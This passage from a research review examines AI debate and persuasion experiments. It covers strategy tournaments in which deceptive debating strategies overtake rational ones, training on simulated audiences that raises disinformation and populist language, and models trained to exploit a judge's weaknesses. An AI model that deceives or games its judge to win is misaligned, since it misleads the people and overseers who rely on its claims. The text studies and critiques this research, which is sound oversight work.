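In the experiments discussed so far, the first debater chose its own answer. Earlier work assigned the answers. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions, with each debater defending a wrong answer half the time. The judge became more accurate, but this design can't make the debaters more truthful, because the rules decide who defends the wrong answer.

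*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) uses similar debates to compare two goals. Both debaters read a short story and argue for opposite answers to a question about it, before a judge who can't see the story. The experiment changes the debaters' instructions but not the models' weights. It starts with 35 strategies in seven families, such as rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. After each tournament, the weaker half of each family drops out, and a language model writes variations on the rest. This continues for 20 generations.

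Reedi and colleagues ranked debate strategies in two ways. In one, strategies rise by winning debates, whether or not they defend the truth. In the other, two strategies form a team and rise when the judge reaches the right answer. The researchers then compared accuracy on the questions used for selection with accuracy on new ones. The gap was up to 13.94% smaller for strategies selected for persuasion, which did at least as well as the others on new questions.

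A group can have a smaller gap without being more accurate. If one group scored 80% on old questions and 70% on new ones, and another scored 72% and 70%, the second would have a much smaller gap but no advantage on new questions. Some test sets had as few as three questions. The persuaders also competed as individuals while the truth-seekers worked in teams, so competition may have helped more than persuasion did.

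Reedi and colleagues also found that higher-ranked strategies led to more accurate judges, with a correlation of 0.89 in one run. That figure covers all seven families, including one that they deliberately kept inept, so it partly reflects the fact that very bad debating doesn't help judges. They measured accuracy after the judge had heard two equally skilled opponents, so it isn't evidence about whether a persuasive strategy is honest when nobody answers it. Rational strategies led for most of an example run with the smallest model, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations.

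In an experiment by Kenton and colleagues, rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards for correct answers did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses stay much the same from one question to the next, whereas each mathematics problem needs its own solution, so tricks that work on the judge are easier to reuse. Reedi and colleagues measured accuracy rather than reward, so this explanation may not apply to their result, but good generalisation alone can't rule it out.

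### Audiences that hear no rebuttal

An opponent that can only make a rival pitch is not much use. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a simulated customer, voter or social media user chooses between two competing messages. The contest is zero-sum, but neither side can point out errors in the other's message, and the simulated audience has no access to the facts behind them.

El and Zou had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each write two messages about the same product, election candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters who chose between the messages. El and Zou trained each model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred and, in one version, to predict the audience's comments as well. The models were instructed to keep their messages faithful to the source.

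The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after the version of training that included comments.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitch | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Election disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populist language | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Social media disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
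| Encouragement of unsafe acts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's rate on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts also became more popular. So competition for readers doesn't always increase disinformation, although nine of the ten rates in the table went up.

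"Disinformation" here means only that GPT-4o found a number or quantitative claim in a message that was missing from the source. This check catches real fabrications, such as a post that turned a report of at least 78 deaths into 80, but it would also count a true statistic that the model added from outside the source. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, misleading sales pitches and populist language still increased on average, but the average change in election disinformation was zero.

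This training doesn't compute an equilibrium, because the model learns once from contests between its own messages and no rival then adapts to the result. El and Zou tested two models, and the trained version usually beat the original by a few percentage points. They didn't test it against an opponent trained to beat it, so the experiment shows which way this reward pushed the models but not where continued competition would end.

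In a test with 38 people, participants also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025, *Science*) reports experiments in which chatbots tried to change the views of nearly 77,000 people on political issues. Extra training made the chatbots up to 51% more persuasive, and different prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also tended to make the chatbots' claims less accurate. No second chatbot argued the other side, so the study can't show whether an opponent would have exposed the false claims or responded with false claims of its own.

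A persuader without an opponent can gain even if it never states a falsehood. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) builds on a theory in which a speaker chooses what to reveal to a rational listener who knows the speaker's aims. Suppose 30% of a shop's products are good, and a customer buys a product only if it has at least a 50% chance of being good. With full information, the customer buys 30% of the products. If the shop instead recommends all the good products and three sevenths of the bad ones, it recommends 60% of its stock. Half of the recommended products are good, so the customer buys them all. A rival able to prove which products were bad would bring sales back down to 30%. Cheng and You trained models as speakers against a fixed listener, with a reward that ignored whether the claim was true. Even a model with 3 billion parameters became much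 more persuasive.

### What an opponent needs

The experiments differ in whether an opponent could point out errors, whether the judge could check the opponent's claims, and whether researchers measured truth separately from winning.

| Study | Could an opponent expose errors? | Could the judge check? | Was truth measured separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes, briefly | Often, but much less after weakening | Yes, by known answers |
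| Wells and colleagues | Yes | Poorly, with the weak judge | Yes, by known answers |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Yes | Reliably in three pairs out of five | Yes, by tests and known solutions |
| Reedi and colleagues | Yes | Not against the story itself | Yes, by known answers |
| El and Zou | No | No | Partly, by comparison with the source |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | No | Only from what participants knew | Yes, by fact-checking |

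The table does not establish that an opponent is what keeps a model honest, because the studies without one also used different models, tasks and audiences. The best evidence is Kenton and colleagues' comparison of Alice alone with Alice and Bob, which kept the starting model, judge and problems the same but changed the learning rate. The evidence that the judge must be able to check the critic has similar limits, since it comes mostly from the weakened judge and from five pairs of models that also differed in other ways.

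Debate has also had the advantage of being tested on questions with definite answers. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones on subjective questions, which most need a judge. Truth is also harder to measure on those questions. Without a measure of truth, the failure would have been easy to miss, because Alice's reward rose further in solo training than in debate with Bob.
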